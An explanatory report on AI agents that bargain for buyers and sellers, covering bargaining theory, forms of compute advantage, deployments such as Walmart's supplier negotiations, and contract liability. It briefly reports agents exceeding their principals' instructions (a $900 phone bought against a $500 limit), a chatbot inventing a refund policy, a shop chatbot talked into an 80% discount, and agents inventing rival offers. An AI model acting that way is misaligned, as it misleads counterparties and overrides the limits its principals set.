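# AI agents that bargain with each other, and whether more computing power wins

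## What does it mean for AI agents to bargain, and what is a compute advantage?

Bargaining is how parties who would all gain from a deal try to agree on its terms. People have long bargained in person or through lawyers and brokers, and they have now begun to use AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions for someone else, such as making or accepting an offer. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe agents that can search for goods, haggle over them and complete the purchase in an online marketplace, and some large retailers and platforms already use such agents. When buyer and seller both use agents, one side may have far more computing power than the other, which raises the question of whether that side gets the better deal.

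### One used laptop

Suppose a woman will sell her used laptop for no less than $300, and a man will pay at most $500 for it. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Any price between them leaves both people better off, and the $200 difference is the surplus, the total gain the deal makes possible. At $400, each side gains $100. At $450, the seller gains $150 and the buyer $50, so the seller gets three quarters of the surplus. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) uses a similar example of a house sale, in which the seller's minimum is £50,000 and the buyer's maximum is £70,000, and treats a player's share of the surplus as the measure of her bargaining power.

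A reservation price often rests on an outside option, which is what a side gets if this negotiation fails. The seller's $300 might be a repair shop's standing offer for the machine. If the shop raises its offer to $420, she has no reason to sell to the buyer for less, and the surplus shrinks to $80.

Neither side knows the other's limit. Economists call relevant information that only one party has "private information", and it is what makes the sale difficult. When the seller refuses $420, the buyer cannot tell whether he has reached her limit or she is bluffing, and at the start neither can be sure that any price would suit them both. Private information may also concern the goods. If the battery dies after an hour, the seller knows it and has a reason to keep quiet. Muthoo points out that a buyer who expects sellers to hide defects will distrust every assurance, so even the owner of a good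 machine may fail to sell it to someone who would have gained by buying it.

A losing deal, which economists call individually irrational, leaves one side worse off than no deal. If the buyer pays $540, he is $40 worse off than if he had walked away. If his maximum had been $250, every price would have been a losing deal for one side or the other, so the right outcome would have been no sale. Delegation adds another way to make a losing deal, because the principal's limit reaches the agent only as an instruction, which the agent may fail to follow. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. His agent bought it at a discount for $900.

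### Creating value and dividing it

If the two sides of the laptop sale agree on any price between their limits, they create a $200 surplus, and the price determines how they split it. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement and division separately. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, and the surplus share is the part of the surplus that each side takes when they do agree. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a simulation of haggling between AI agents, measures division more crudely, as the seller's gain minus the buyer's. For the laptop, this seller's advantage is zero at $400 and $100 at $450.

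An agent can win a high share of the surplus in the sales it completes and still bargain poorly, because it loses too many sales. Suppose the seller's agent has ten such laptops to sell to ten such buyers. If it settles at $400 every time, it earns its principal $1,000. If it holds out for $450 and four buyers walk away, its share of each completed sale rises from half to three quarters, but it earns only $900 (six times $150). The buyers' combined gain falls from $1,000 to $300. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the textbook term "negotiator's dilemma" for this tension between pressing for a larger share of the value and reaching an agreement at all.

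The terms of a deal can also change the total surplus. Suppose the seller has a spare charger worth $5 to her and $30 to the buyer. Including it adds $25 to the surplus, and a slightly higher price then leaves both of them better off. Business contracts contain many such terms. In the supply-chain simulations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the agents agree on both an order quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand is. The quantity affects the size of the surplus, while the payment only divides it.

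### How a language-model agent negotiates

Earlier negotiating programs exchanged numbers in fixed formats. Most newer agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, so they can argue, flatter and plead as well as bid.

Such an agent starts from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given before the conversation. In the simulator that Bergemann and colleagues built, the prompt holds the agent's role, its reservation price, the formula for its gain, a description of the item, and advice on tactics, such as opening with an aggressive offer and conceding at a measured pace. When an agent acts for a real principal, someone has to collect this kind of information first. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long trial market among the AI company's employees, its model Claude interviewed each participant about what they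 wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style. The answers shaped that person's agent, which had to guess anything the interview missed.

Once bargaining begins, the model receives these instructions again at every turn, along with the record of offers and messages so far, which together serve as its memory of the negotiation. Liu and colleagues require each reply to have three parts: private reasoning, a message to the other side, and a formal action from a short list (offer to buy at a price, offer to sell at a price, accept, reject, quit). If the seller's agent asks $480 for the laptop, the buyer's agent might reason that this is within its $500 limit but would gain its principal only $20. It might then write a friendly message about the age of the battery and enter a formal bid of $340. The software removes the reasoning before passing the turn to the seller's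 agent, which could otherwise see the $500 limit and ask for that price.

Separating talk from formal action matters because ordinary conversation is ambiguous about money. "I could maybe do $400" may be an offer, a hint or a bluff. When only the formal action is binding, a program can determine exactly what each side agreed to and calculate what each gained. Some agents can also do things other than bid. The agents that Bergemann and colleagues study, for example, can look up past market prices or wait for the other side to move.

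The exchange ends when one agent accepts or walks away, or when it reaches a limit on rounds, which is ten in both that simulator and *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. The rules differ between settings and affect the result. In *Used Car Salesbots?* the two agents name prices at the same time, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, the deal closes at the midpoint, so the laptop sells for $400 if the bid is $420 and the ask is $380. Project Deal had no fixed script. Its agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers in plain language, and closed deals without asking their principals for approval.

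### Four forms of compute advantage

Compute is the industry's word for computing power, and one side has a compute advantage when it has more compute than the other. The term covers four things that cost money in different places.

One side may have a more capable model. Much of the computing power behind this advantage was used in training, before the negotiation started, and the principal benefits from it by paying for access to the model. The capability gap is the difference in general ability between the two sides' models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, measure capability by a model's Elo score, a rating method borrowed from chess, on LMArena, a public site where people vote between pairs of answers. In the laptop sale, the better model might infer from the buyer's wording that he needs the machine by Monday, or it might simply keep to its own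 limit through twenty messages of pressure.

The same model can also use more test-time compute, meaning computation during the negotiation itself. The agent may reason longer before each offer, or draft several offers and choose among them. It may also simulate how the opponent would respond, an approach that *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, explores for agents that negotiate repeatedly. The principal pays for this computation in every negotiation, since providers usually charge by the amount of text a model processes and writes.

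Premium tiers of AI services supply stronger reasoning or faster responses, as Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic Inequality*, and a customer may want one without the other. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, foresee "high-frequency negotiation", similar to the trading programs that react to stock-market signals within fractions of a second. How much speed matters depends on the competition and the time available. If ten buyers spot the laptop at a bargain price, the first to accept gets it, but when two agents have all week and no rivals, answering in one second rather than sixty changes very little.

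Finally, one side may run more agents. A buyer with forty agents can open talks with forty sellers at once and take the best price that any of them obtains. This improves his outside option, so he loses little by refusing any one seller. A seller can do the same with buyers, but then faces a choice described in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) between screening widely for the buyer who secretly values the item most and bargaining hard with one. Sharp and colleagues warn, however, that adding agents brings sharply diminishing returns when the agents are much alike. Forty copies that read the same listings in the same way, for example, will tend to find the same laptop.

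An advantage in one of these four does not guarantee an advantage in another. Longer reasoning delays the offer, so a side that uses a lot of test-time compute loses speed unless it also pays for faster hardware. The four also affect different parts of the bargain. An agent with a weak model can still win a race to accept a posted price. If the seller reveals nothing about her $300 floor, the buyer's agent cannot learn it by reasoning for an hour. And a poor bargainer with forty sellers to choose from may pay less than an excellent one with a single seller.

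Some differences between agents have little to do with compute. Sharp and colleagues note that agents vary in disposition, and that an aggressive disposition can help in a negotiation but hurt in customer service. Two agents with the same model and budget may get quite different prices because one principal asked its agent to be polite.

### What would count as dominance

Several writers expect the better-equipped side to come out ahead. Tomašev and colleagues think the most capable agents, with the most compute and information, may give their users a larger advantage than similarly privileged people have in markets today, because agents can interact much more often. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) raises the worry that people with more resources could use their agents to dominate people with fewer. It leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequalities,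 since agents might also free users from some of the power that online platforms now hold over them.

Bargaining dominance, the strong version of the claim, means systematically taking the larger part of the surplus, across settings, because of a compute advantage. It is harder to show than it looks, because an agent can benefit from a compute advantage without dominating. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average price over thousands of laptop sales is $430 when both agents run the same model. The seller gets 65% of the surplus, perhaps because selling is the easier role, and compute does not explain it. If the seller gets a stronger model, the average price rises to $450. If the buyer gets that model instead, the average falls to $410. The stronger model improves the price by $20 for whichever agent has it, which is a real compute advantage. It is not dominance, because the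 buyer with the stronger model still gets only 45% of the surplus. Dominance would require the average price to be above $400 when the seller has the stronger model and below $400 when the buyer has it.

Testing for a compute advantage therefore requires a baseline and a swap. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) compares "imbalanced games", in which one side's agent is much stronger, with matches between equally strong agents. Failed negotiations also have to count as zero, or an agent that drives away four buyers in ten will look better than it is. Outside options, information and instructions have to stay the same in the matches being compared. A big retailer's agent, for example, may get low prices because suppliers depend on the retailer's business, and a cheap model might have got them too. The pattern would then have to hold for other goods and under other rules of exchange.

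A stronger agent may also leave the weaker side better off. Zhang and colleagues ask whether greater capability increases the joint surplus or extracts an unfair share from weaker counterparts. In the laptop sale, a stronger agent could think to include the spare charger, which can help both principals, or it could notice and exploit the buyer's Monday deadline, which helps only its own principal.

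How much the richer side's advantage matters depends largely on whether the gains from extra compute level off. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that they may, in which case a cheap agent would be good enough for most people and most purposes, even if the best systems kept some edge. If instead each increase in compute wins a further share of the surplus, the richer side stays ahead however good cheap agents become, at least until the next increase costs more than the extra share is worth.

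## Where do AI agents already buy, sell and negotiate?

Most AI agents that spend money in late 2026 find a product, add it to a basket and pay the listed price without bargaining. Agents that haggle work mainly for large companies buying from small suppliers and for people trading on Chinese platforms. This difference affects which kinds of compute advantage can matter. When the price is fixed, an agent can save its principal money only by finding a cheaper seller or getting to a good deal before other buyers. Running more agents or faster ones may help with that, but better negotiating skill does not.

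### Shopping agents that pay the asking price

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its always-on agents, called dots, buy things for some US subscribers. Before each purchase, the user checks the items, total and card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). Merchants keep control of pricing, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents handle whole purchases within limits the users set.

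Walmart, the largest American chain to welcome outside agents, has announced that customers will be able to approve every purchase or let an agent spend up to a limit such as $50 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, including Meta's Muse, and promotes its own.

### Supplier negotiation at Walmart

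The best-documented bargaining agent comes from Pactum, a software company whose first customer was Walmart. Walmart gives the agent a budget and requirements, and the agent negotiates discounts, prices and payment terms with suppliers' human salespeople. It handles contracts too small to justify much of a human buyer's time.

In the pilot, Walmart invited 100 suppliers of things like shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average, according to Harvard Business Review figures quoted by ProcureCon Supply Chain. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and gained an average of 35 extra days to pay. By April 2023, Walmart said the chatbot was reaching agreement with about 68% of the suppliers approached and saving 3% on average, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence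 nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*.

Other figures come only from Pactum, which sells the system. A Pactum co-founder told Fortune (2021) that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each supplier deal. Pactum also claimed to have helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once, according to FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Even Walmart's current use of the software is hard to confirm, since Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) could attribute it only to Pactum's website.

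Part of Walmart's gain probably comes at the supplier's expense. Suppose a supplier invoices $100,000 and borrows at 8% a year. Waiting 35 more days for payment costs it about $770 in interest, and a 1.5% price cut costs it another $1,500. The supplier may accept this to keep the customer, or because it gets something in return, such as a longer contract. The published averages do not show which.

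They also don't show that Pactum's software bargains well. Walmart would probably not have negotiated many of these contracts without the software, so a 3% saving mostly measures what Walmart gains by asking. Walmart's size would also give a human buyer a strong bargaining position. Computing power helps Walmart here by letting it run many agents at once. Holding 2,000 conversations simultaneously would take a great many human buyers, and each supplier faces a company that can do without that supplier.

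Pactum has competitors. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* lists Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit, which manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers.

### Alibaba's sourcing and resale agents

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, sells similar help to small firms. Its Accio agents search for suppliers, contact them and negotiate. *Alibaba's Accio Work Now Powers 230,000 Online Stores Globally* (2026), from Alibaba International, describes a Prague museum whose agents negotiated with manufacturers over a line of souvenirs, but does not give the prices they obtained. *百万源头工厂开始用AI管全盘生意，1688全面接入Accio* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 新快报, reported that in October 2026 Alibaba's wholesale platform 1688 opened Accio to its more than 100 million yearly buyers and more than a million factories. All these user figures come from Alibaba.

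In *Alibaba's Accio Cuts AI Costs for E-Commerce Tasks by Over 50%* (2026), the company says Accio gives routine work to small, cheap models and keeps more capable ones for tasks that need deeper reasoning. Two firms using Accio may therefore negotiate with different amounts of computing power.

More is public about Alibaba's agent for Xianyu, its second-hand marketplace. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that thousands of individual sellers tested. One module extracts the buyer's price from the chat, including indirect offers such as "how about 20% off?". Another picks a move, such as a counteroffer or a refusal, taking into account what the buyer might do next. It pairs the move with a randomly chosen persuasion technique, such as stressing quality or hinting that the item may sell soon. If the move needs a price, the agent draws one at random from a range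 based on the seller's minimum and the buyer's latest offer. A language model then writes the message.

The full system closed 69% of sales in the team's evaluation, against 55% for the baseline model. Its prices averaged 15% of the way from the seller's minimum to the asking price, compared with 5% for the baseline. For a laptop with a $300 minimum and a $500 asking price, that is $331 instead of $310. The price-reading module alone produced nearly all of this improvement (68% and 15%). The figures warrant some caution because the team works for Alibaba and used another AI model to judge when a deal had happened. Still, they suggest the baseline was losing sales because it misread numbers, which a more capable model might not do.

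Buyers have started to haggle through agents too. 世界新聞網's *210→180元 AI「無限循環砍價」太神 商家急貼公告求放過* describes Chinese shoppers using AI tools to bargain with shops' customer service. One got the price of an iron pan cut from 210 to 180 yuan, and another got 200 yuan off a floor washer. A shop selling anime merchandise then asked customers to stop "circular" AI bargaining because the repeated requests were taking up its staff's time. Because an agent can repeat a request at almost no cost while the shop pays staff to reply, the buyer has an edge even if the agent argues badly.

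### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a small firm asks its agent to buy ten office chairs, listed at $100 each.

The agent first has to find sellers that will deal with software. OpenAI advises shops to upload product feeds with current prices and stock. Google and Shopify's Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard, has each merchant publish a list of what its checkout supports, so the agent knows this in advance. Google's Agent2Agent protocol gives agents from different makers a common way to exchange messages.

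The seller then needs to know whose agent this is and whether the firm authorised it to buy. Web Bot Auth, a method that OpenAI asks merchants to support, lets a website verify a bot's signed requests. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent makes a record of the buyer's intent part of the payment, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Walmart's planned profiles would give each agent a separate identity inside the customer's account.

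A shop that can identify an agent can also turn it away. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon without identifying itself. A district court temporarily barred the agent from the site, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order in August 2026. It reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, as The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains. The ruling covered only computer-access law and left other claims open, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon still blocked Muse the next month, and running more agents helps a buyer little at a shop that blocks them all.

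The checkout protocol that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe has four operations: create, update, complete and cancel a checkout, according to Silk Road Nexus in *OpenAI Killed Instant Checkout. OpenAI's failure is not an Agentic commerce failure*. None of these is a counteroffer, so if the firm's agent wants the chairs for $85 each, it has to negotiate somewhere else, such as in a chat window, by email or in messages to a seller's agent.

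The user or an agent then has to commit to the deal. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user commits by approving the purchase. When an agent buys under a spending limit, its own click can bind the user. In a negotiation between two agents, a formal acceptance that no person sees can be binding.

Finally, the firm pays. With ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues a substitute card number with its own expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. The seller's fraud software may still reject the order because it looks automated. McConnon's *AI shops, so you don't drop* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which also covers payment and tries to settle who is accountable for a fraudulent purchase.

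| Protocol | Main backers | What it handles | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent | Google, Linux Foundation | Messages between agents | IBM merged its own protocol with it in 2025 |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google | Payment and accountability | Launched in 2025 with over 60 partners |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI, Stripe | Checkout | Still in use, but OpenAI has cut back the ChatGPT feature built on it |
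| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, Shopify | Merchant capabilities, checkout | Launched January 2026; purchases inside Google's AI products began in Canada in November |

The cutback in the third row concerns Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT from September 2025. Merchants thought its 4% fee was too high, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI blamed a lack of flexibility and now lets merchants use their own checkouts, Payments Dive reported. *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy w USA* describes the Canadian launch and mentions an Okta survey in which only 31% of respondents would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked.

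### How often both sides are agents

There appears to be no public count of deals in which both sides used agents. The number is probably small, since agent purchases of every kind remain rare. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said in late 2026 that the market was in its early days, with volumes rising weekly but not yet significant overall. Walmart's software has mostly negotiated with human salespeople, and FishBargain answers human buyers.

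Buyers' and sellers' agents are most likely to meet in China. 世界新聞網's *「別想掏空我錢包」…整頓雙11 年輕人找AI當購物軍師* reports that more than 90% of Chinese online merchants use AI tools for work that includes customer service, so some shoppers' haggling agents have presumably been talking to other software. In June 2026 Xianyu was testing two free assistants, according to 读佳's *闲鱼内测两大AI助手“鱼买买”“鱼卖卖”，丁健的AI版图复现* (2026). The buyer's assistant can ask sellers about an item's condition and whether the price is negotiable, and the seller's can answer routine questions automatically, so the two could soon be talking to each other about the same used item.

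Most of the evidence on bargaining between agents so far comes from experiments, including Anthropic's trial markets among its employees. Anthropic is preparing its agents for wider use by asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, according to Loupia (2026) in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*.

### Who pays for a bad deal

If an agent accepts a poor price, the person or company it acts for will usually have to honour it. The main American statute on electronic contracts, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, covers 49 states and the District of Columbia, and New York has its own law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two software agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Future of Privacy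 Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's AI agents can probably bind the people they act for to contracts.

Agents that exceed their instructions are a harder case. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the same act's provisions on errors release a user whose agent exceeded its authority. Under the doctrine of ratification, someone who learns of an unauthorised deal made on their behalf and keeps its benefits has in effect approved it. Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman, two legal scholars interviewed for Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming*, think this could bind companies to contracts their agents negotiated.

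When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline argued that the bot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the passenger C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). In a case closer to bargaining, the owner of a small British business wrote on Reddit that a customer had spent an hour talking the shop's chatbot into an 80% discount, then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The owner cancelled the order and the customer threatened to sue, according to 星岛头条's *AI客服传「自作主张」生成两折优惠 英国小店取消订单 恐陷入法律纠纷* (2026). The owner's account is the only source for this story.

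Business users may struggle to pass the loss on to the company that supplied the agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that one large provider's terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that should buy ten $100 chairs and instead buys one chair a thousand times. The customer could argue that the provider was grossly negligent to try to recover more than the contract's cap on damages.

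These remedies deal with malfunctions, false statements and unauthorised purchases. Losing at bargaining is a different kind of harm. The man whose agent paid $900 for a phone after he had asked to spend $500 could at least argue that it exceeded its authority. If he had set a limit of $1,000 and the seller's stronger agent had talked his agent up to $990 without lying, he would probably have no claim against anyone.

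## Where does computing power enter the theory of bargaining?

The best-known theories of bargaining leave computing power out. Economists once attributed the division of a surplus to "bargaining ability", a vague quality that no model described. The mathematician John Nash then built a theory that assumes equal ability, and much of the later work followed him. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of that work, treats the question of how to improve one's bargaining skills as psychology and sets it aside.

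These theories still help because they show that patience, outside options, deadlines and private information decide the split between two equally good bargainers. More computing power can help an agent only by changing one of these or by exploiting an opponent that plays worse than the theory assumes. Computing appears only in more specialised work, where agents must calculate what a deal is worth or where machines of different sizes play each other many times.

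### Nash's equally skilled bargainers

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are "equal in bargaining skill". He asked which deal would meet a few reasonable conditions, without modeling their offers. No other available deal should be better for both. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they should gain equally, which is how Nash expressed equal skill mathematically.

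The only deal that meets all these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two people's gains, each measured from what that person would have without a deal. For the laptop with a $300 minimum and a $500 maximum, the product at price p is (p − 300) × (500 − p). It is 7,500 at $450 and peaks at 10,000 at $400, so the two people split the $200 surplus evenly.

Nash's own example takes more work to solve. Bill and Jack barter nine items, including a pen worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for the pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves him 12 better off and Jack 5. With money, they would choose the swap with the largest total gain, 18, and a cash payment would leave each with a gain of 9. The theory assumes that they find these swaps. Nine items can be divided in 512 ways, which a patient person could check by hand, but forty items can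 be divided in about a trillion.

Two language-model agents may fit neither of Nash's main assumptions, because their models can differ in capability and each agent usually sees only its own principal's limit. Economists often relax Nash's rule by giving each side a weight, so that a seller with a weight of 0.75 gets three quarters of the surplus and sells the laptop for $450. Such a weight could describe the effect of a better model. But the theory gives no way to calculate it from the models' capabilities, so someone would have to measure it by running negotiations.

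### Alternating offers and patience

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the bargaining process itself. Two players, A and B, divide a pie of size 1. A proposes a split, and B either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counteroffer in the next round. They can alternate offers forever, but delay makes any deal worth less. If B's discount factor dB is 0.8, a deal in the next round is worth 80% as much to B as the same deal now.

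Suppose A keeps a share x whenever A proposes, and B keeps a share y whenever B proposes. If B rejects A's offer, he can get y one round later, which is worth dB × y to him today. A offers him exactly that and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − dB × y. The same reasoning applied to B's offers gives y = 1 − dA × x. Combining the two equations gives A's share:

x = (1 − dB) / (1 − dA × dB)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome that does not rest on threats a player would not carry out. B accepts A's first offer, so the players lose nothing to delay.

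With dA = 0.9 and dB = 0.8, A gets 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%. If A is selling the laptop, the price is about $443. With both at 0.9, A gets 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%, and the price is about $405. A gets the 3 percentage points above half because it moves first. Patience matters more than moving first, since in the first example A would still have got 64% if B, the less patient agent, had made the first offer.

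The formula has no term for intelligence, and the discount factors describe how patient the principals are. An AI agent loses nothing by waiting, but a firm that needs chairs by Friday may lose a great deal. A gap in capability between the agents could matter only if one of them makes mistakes. In the first example, B should refuse any offer below 29%. If B's agent runs on a weak model that would accept 15%, and A's agent has worked this out, A can take 85%. Rubinstein's theory excludes this case by assuming that both players reason perfectly and know each other's patience.

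Speed has a clearer place in the model. Binmore and colleagues show that the first mover's edge disappears as the gap between offers shrinks. If each side loses 10% of the deal's value per day of delay and a round takes an hour, the first proposer gets 50.1%. The same equations can also cover agents that respond at different speeds. If A needs one hour to make a counteroffer and B needs three, with equal daily losses from delay, A's share rises to about 75%, because A loses less by rejecting an offer than B does. A would get the same share if both were equally fast and A were three times as patient.

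This advantage is fragile at machine speed. Binmore and colleagues note that if the players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and the discount factor per round is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its own plan alone. They think this rarely matters for people, but it could matter for software. With a $200 surplus, prices in whole cents and a loss of 10% a day, any division can be an equilibrium once a round takes less than about 40 seconds. Waiting another round then loses less than about a cent, so neither side gains by conceding a cent to avoid the wait, and the model no longer predicts a price.

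Rubinstein also analysed players who pay a fixed cost per round instead of losing a percentage. This version suits agents whose principals pay a model provider for every message. Suppose each round costs A 2 cents and B 10 cents because B uses a more expensive model. If A makes the first offer, A gets the whole $200. If B makes it, B gets 2 cents. Each extra round costs B more, so in theory A can exploit the difference until B has nothing left to give up. An 8-cent difference is unlikely to decide a real negotiation over a laptop, but the result shows that spending more on test-time compute can weaken an agent's position if the only benefit is being able to keep bargaining.

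People do not follow the theory closely. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness shaped the results along with rationality. Players adjusted their opening proposals in response to the previous game's agreement and tended to refuse unequal offers. Language models are trained on text that people wrote, so they may behave similarly. A tendency to refuse unequal offers would protect a weaker agent from some of the splits that the formula predicts.

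### When an outside option changes the price

A buyer can use extra agents to look for rival offers, but two versions of the theory disagree about how such outside options affect bargaining, and so about how much the search helps. Suppose the laptop's seller won't take less than $300, and a repair shop also offers to buy it. One common method treats the shop's price as what she gets without a deal with the buyer, then splits the remaining surplus by Nash's rule. The other adds the shop to the alternating-offers game to determine whether she would ever sell to it.

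| Shop's offer | Nash's rule with the shop as the fallback | Alternating offers in quick rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $350 | $425 | $400 |
| $420 | $460 | $420 |

In the game, a $350 offer from the shop does not change the price, because the seller can get $400 by staying and the buyer knows it. If the shop offers $420, the seller would leave rather than accept less, so the buyer matches the offer but has no reason to go higher. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested both methods and found that the strategic analysis, in which outside offers matter only if a bargainer would take them, performed well against the conventional one.

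For a buyer with forty agents, this means that thirty-nine offers of $440 for the same kind of laptop do not help if he would have paid $400 anyway, but one offer of $370 saves him $30. More agents improve his chance of finding that offer, but they do not strengthen his negotiating agent until one of them finds it. The result also assumes that the seller believes him about the rival offer. Language-model agents can invent one, and a seller's agent that cannot check may ignore true claims or make concessions in response to false ones.

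### Waiting for the other side's deadline

When agents face firm deadlines, even their patience no longer affects the outcome. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) studies automated agents that each have a private deadline and can make or accept offers at any moment. In the only equilibrium, both agents wait until the first deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything.

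Suppose the laptop's buyer must have a machine by Monday and the seller has until Wednesday, but neither knows the other's deadline. If the buyer offers $400 on Saturday, the seller infers that he is short of time and refuses. If she accepted, he would learn that he had offered too much and could have done better by outwaiting her. Because any serious offer puts the person who makes it at a disadvantage, both stay silent until Monday, when the buyer pays $500. Sandholm and Vulkan found that in most cases neither patience nor attitude to risk affects what an agent gets.

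A better model would not help here, because an agent that could infer the Monday deadline from the buyer's wording would get the same $500 as one that waited. But a limit on compute can itself act as a deadline. If a principal allows its agent 50 messages and the other side's agent can send 5,000, the agent with the lower limit has to settle or leave first. The other side then benefits from being able to negotiate for longer, even if its model is no better.

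Few language-model agents behave like this. Most answer as soon as a message arrives, and simulators usually give both sides the same limit on rounds. Agents can also lose track of how many rounds remain, but theory suggests this may not always hurt them. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models a responder with imperfect memory who cannot tell whether the deadline has arrived. The proposer keeps making the offer she prefers, and the responder sometimes rejects it in the hope of a better one, which she may make in the last period to save the deal. His confusion gives him bargaining power because he can reasonably reject an offer that a player with perfect memory would have to accept.

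### Private values and lost trades

Even two excellent agents will sometimes fail to agree when a deal would help both. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller and a buyer of one object, each of whom knows their own value for it but only the range and odds of the other's. They proved that if the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no procedure can make the two trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher without an outsider adding money or one side expecting to lose by taking part.

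The proof covers all procedures at once because, for any rules and any strategies, however subtle, one can imagine a broker who asks both sides for their true values and then carries out the deal those strategies would have produced. The proof therefore only needs to examine procedures in which each side does best by reporting honestly. Such a procedure must leave a buyer with a high value at least as much as he could gain by pretending to have a low one, and it must give the seller a similar reward for honesty. These rewards add up to more than the trades are worth.

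Suppose a buyer and a seller each value a laptop at an amount equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. A procedure that completed every worthwhile trade would need an average subsidy of $167 per negotiation, which equals the average gain per negotiation. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $250. It completes 56% of the worthwhile trades but captures 84% of the possible gains, because the trades it misses are those with the smallest gains.

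A single round of simultaneous bidding with trade at the midpoint, as in *Used Car Salesbots?*, reaches this limit. The seller's best ask is two thirds of her value plus $250, and the buyer's best bid is two thirds of his value plus $83. With the usual values of $300 and $500, she asks $450 and he bids $417, so they don't trade, although a deal would have created a $200 gain. If his value were $600, he would bid $483, and they would trade at $467.

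More reasoning cannot help a pair of agents beat this limit, since the theorem already assumes that both use their best strategies. A compute advantage could still matter if it helps one agent infer the other side's private value. Suppose the seller's agent can use the buyer's messages and past purchases to work out the most he will pay, and can make an offer that he believes is final. It offers the laptop for just under $500 and he accepts. Every worthwhile trade then happens, and the seller takes nearly all the gain. A capability gap could therefore increase the total surplus while dividing it less equally.

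Language-model agents may also break the theorem's assumptions in ways that increase trade. An agent that accepts losing deals will complete more sales, including some that should not happen. An agent that reveals its principal's true limit when asked gives up the private information that prevents some worthwhile trades, so two such agents could complete all of them. But if only one side's agent reveals its limit, the other side can take nearly the whole surplus. Training a model to be truthful could therefore cost its users money in negotiations against agents that bluff.

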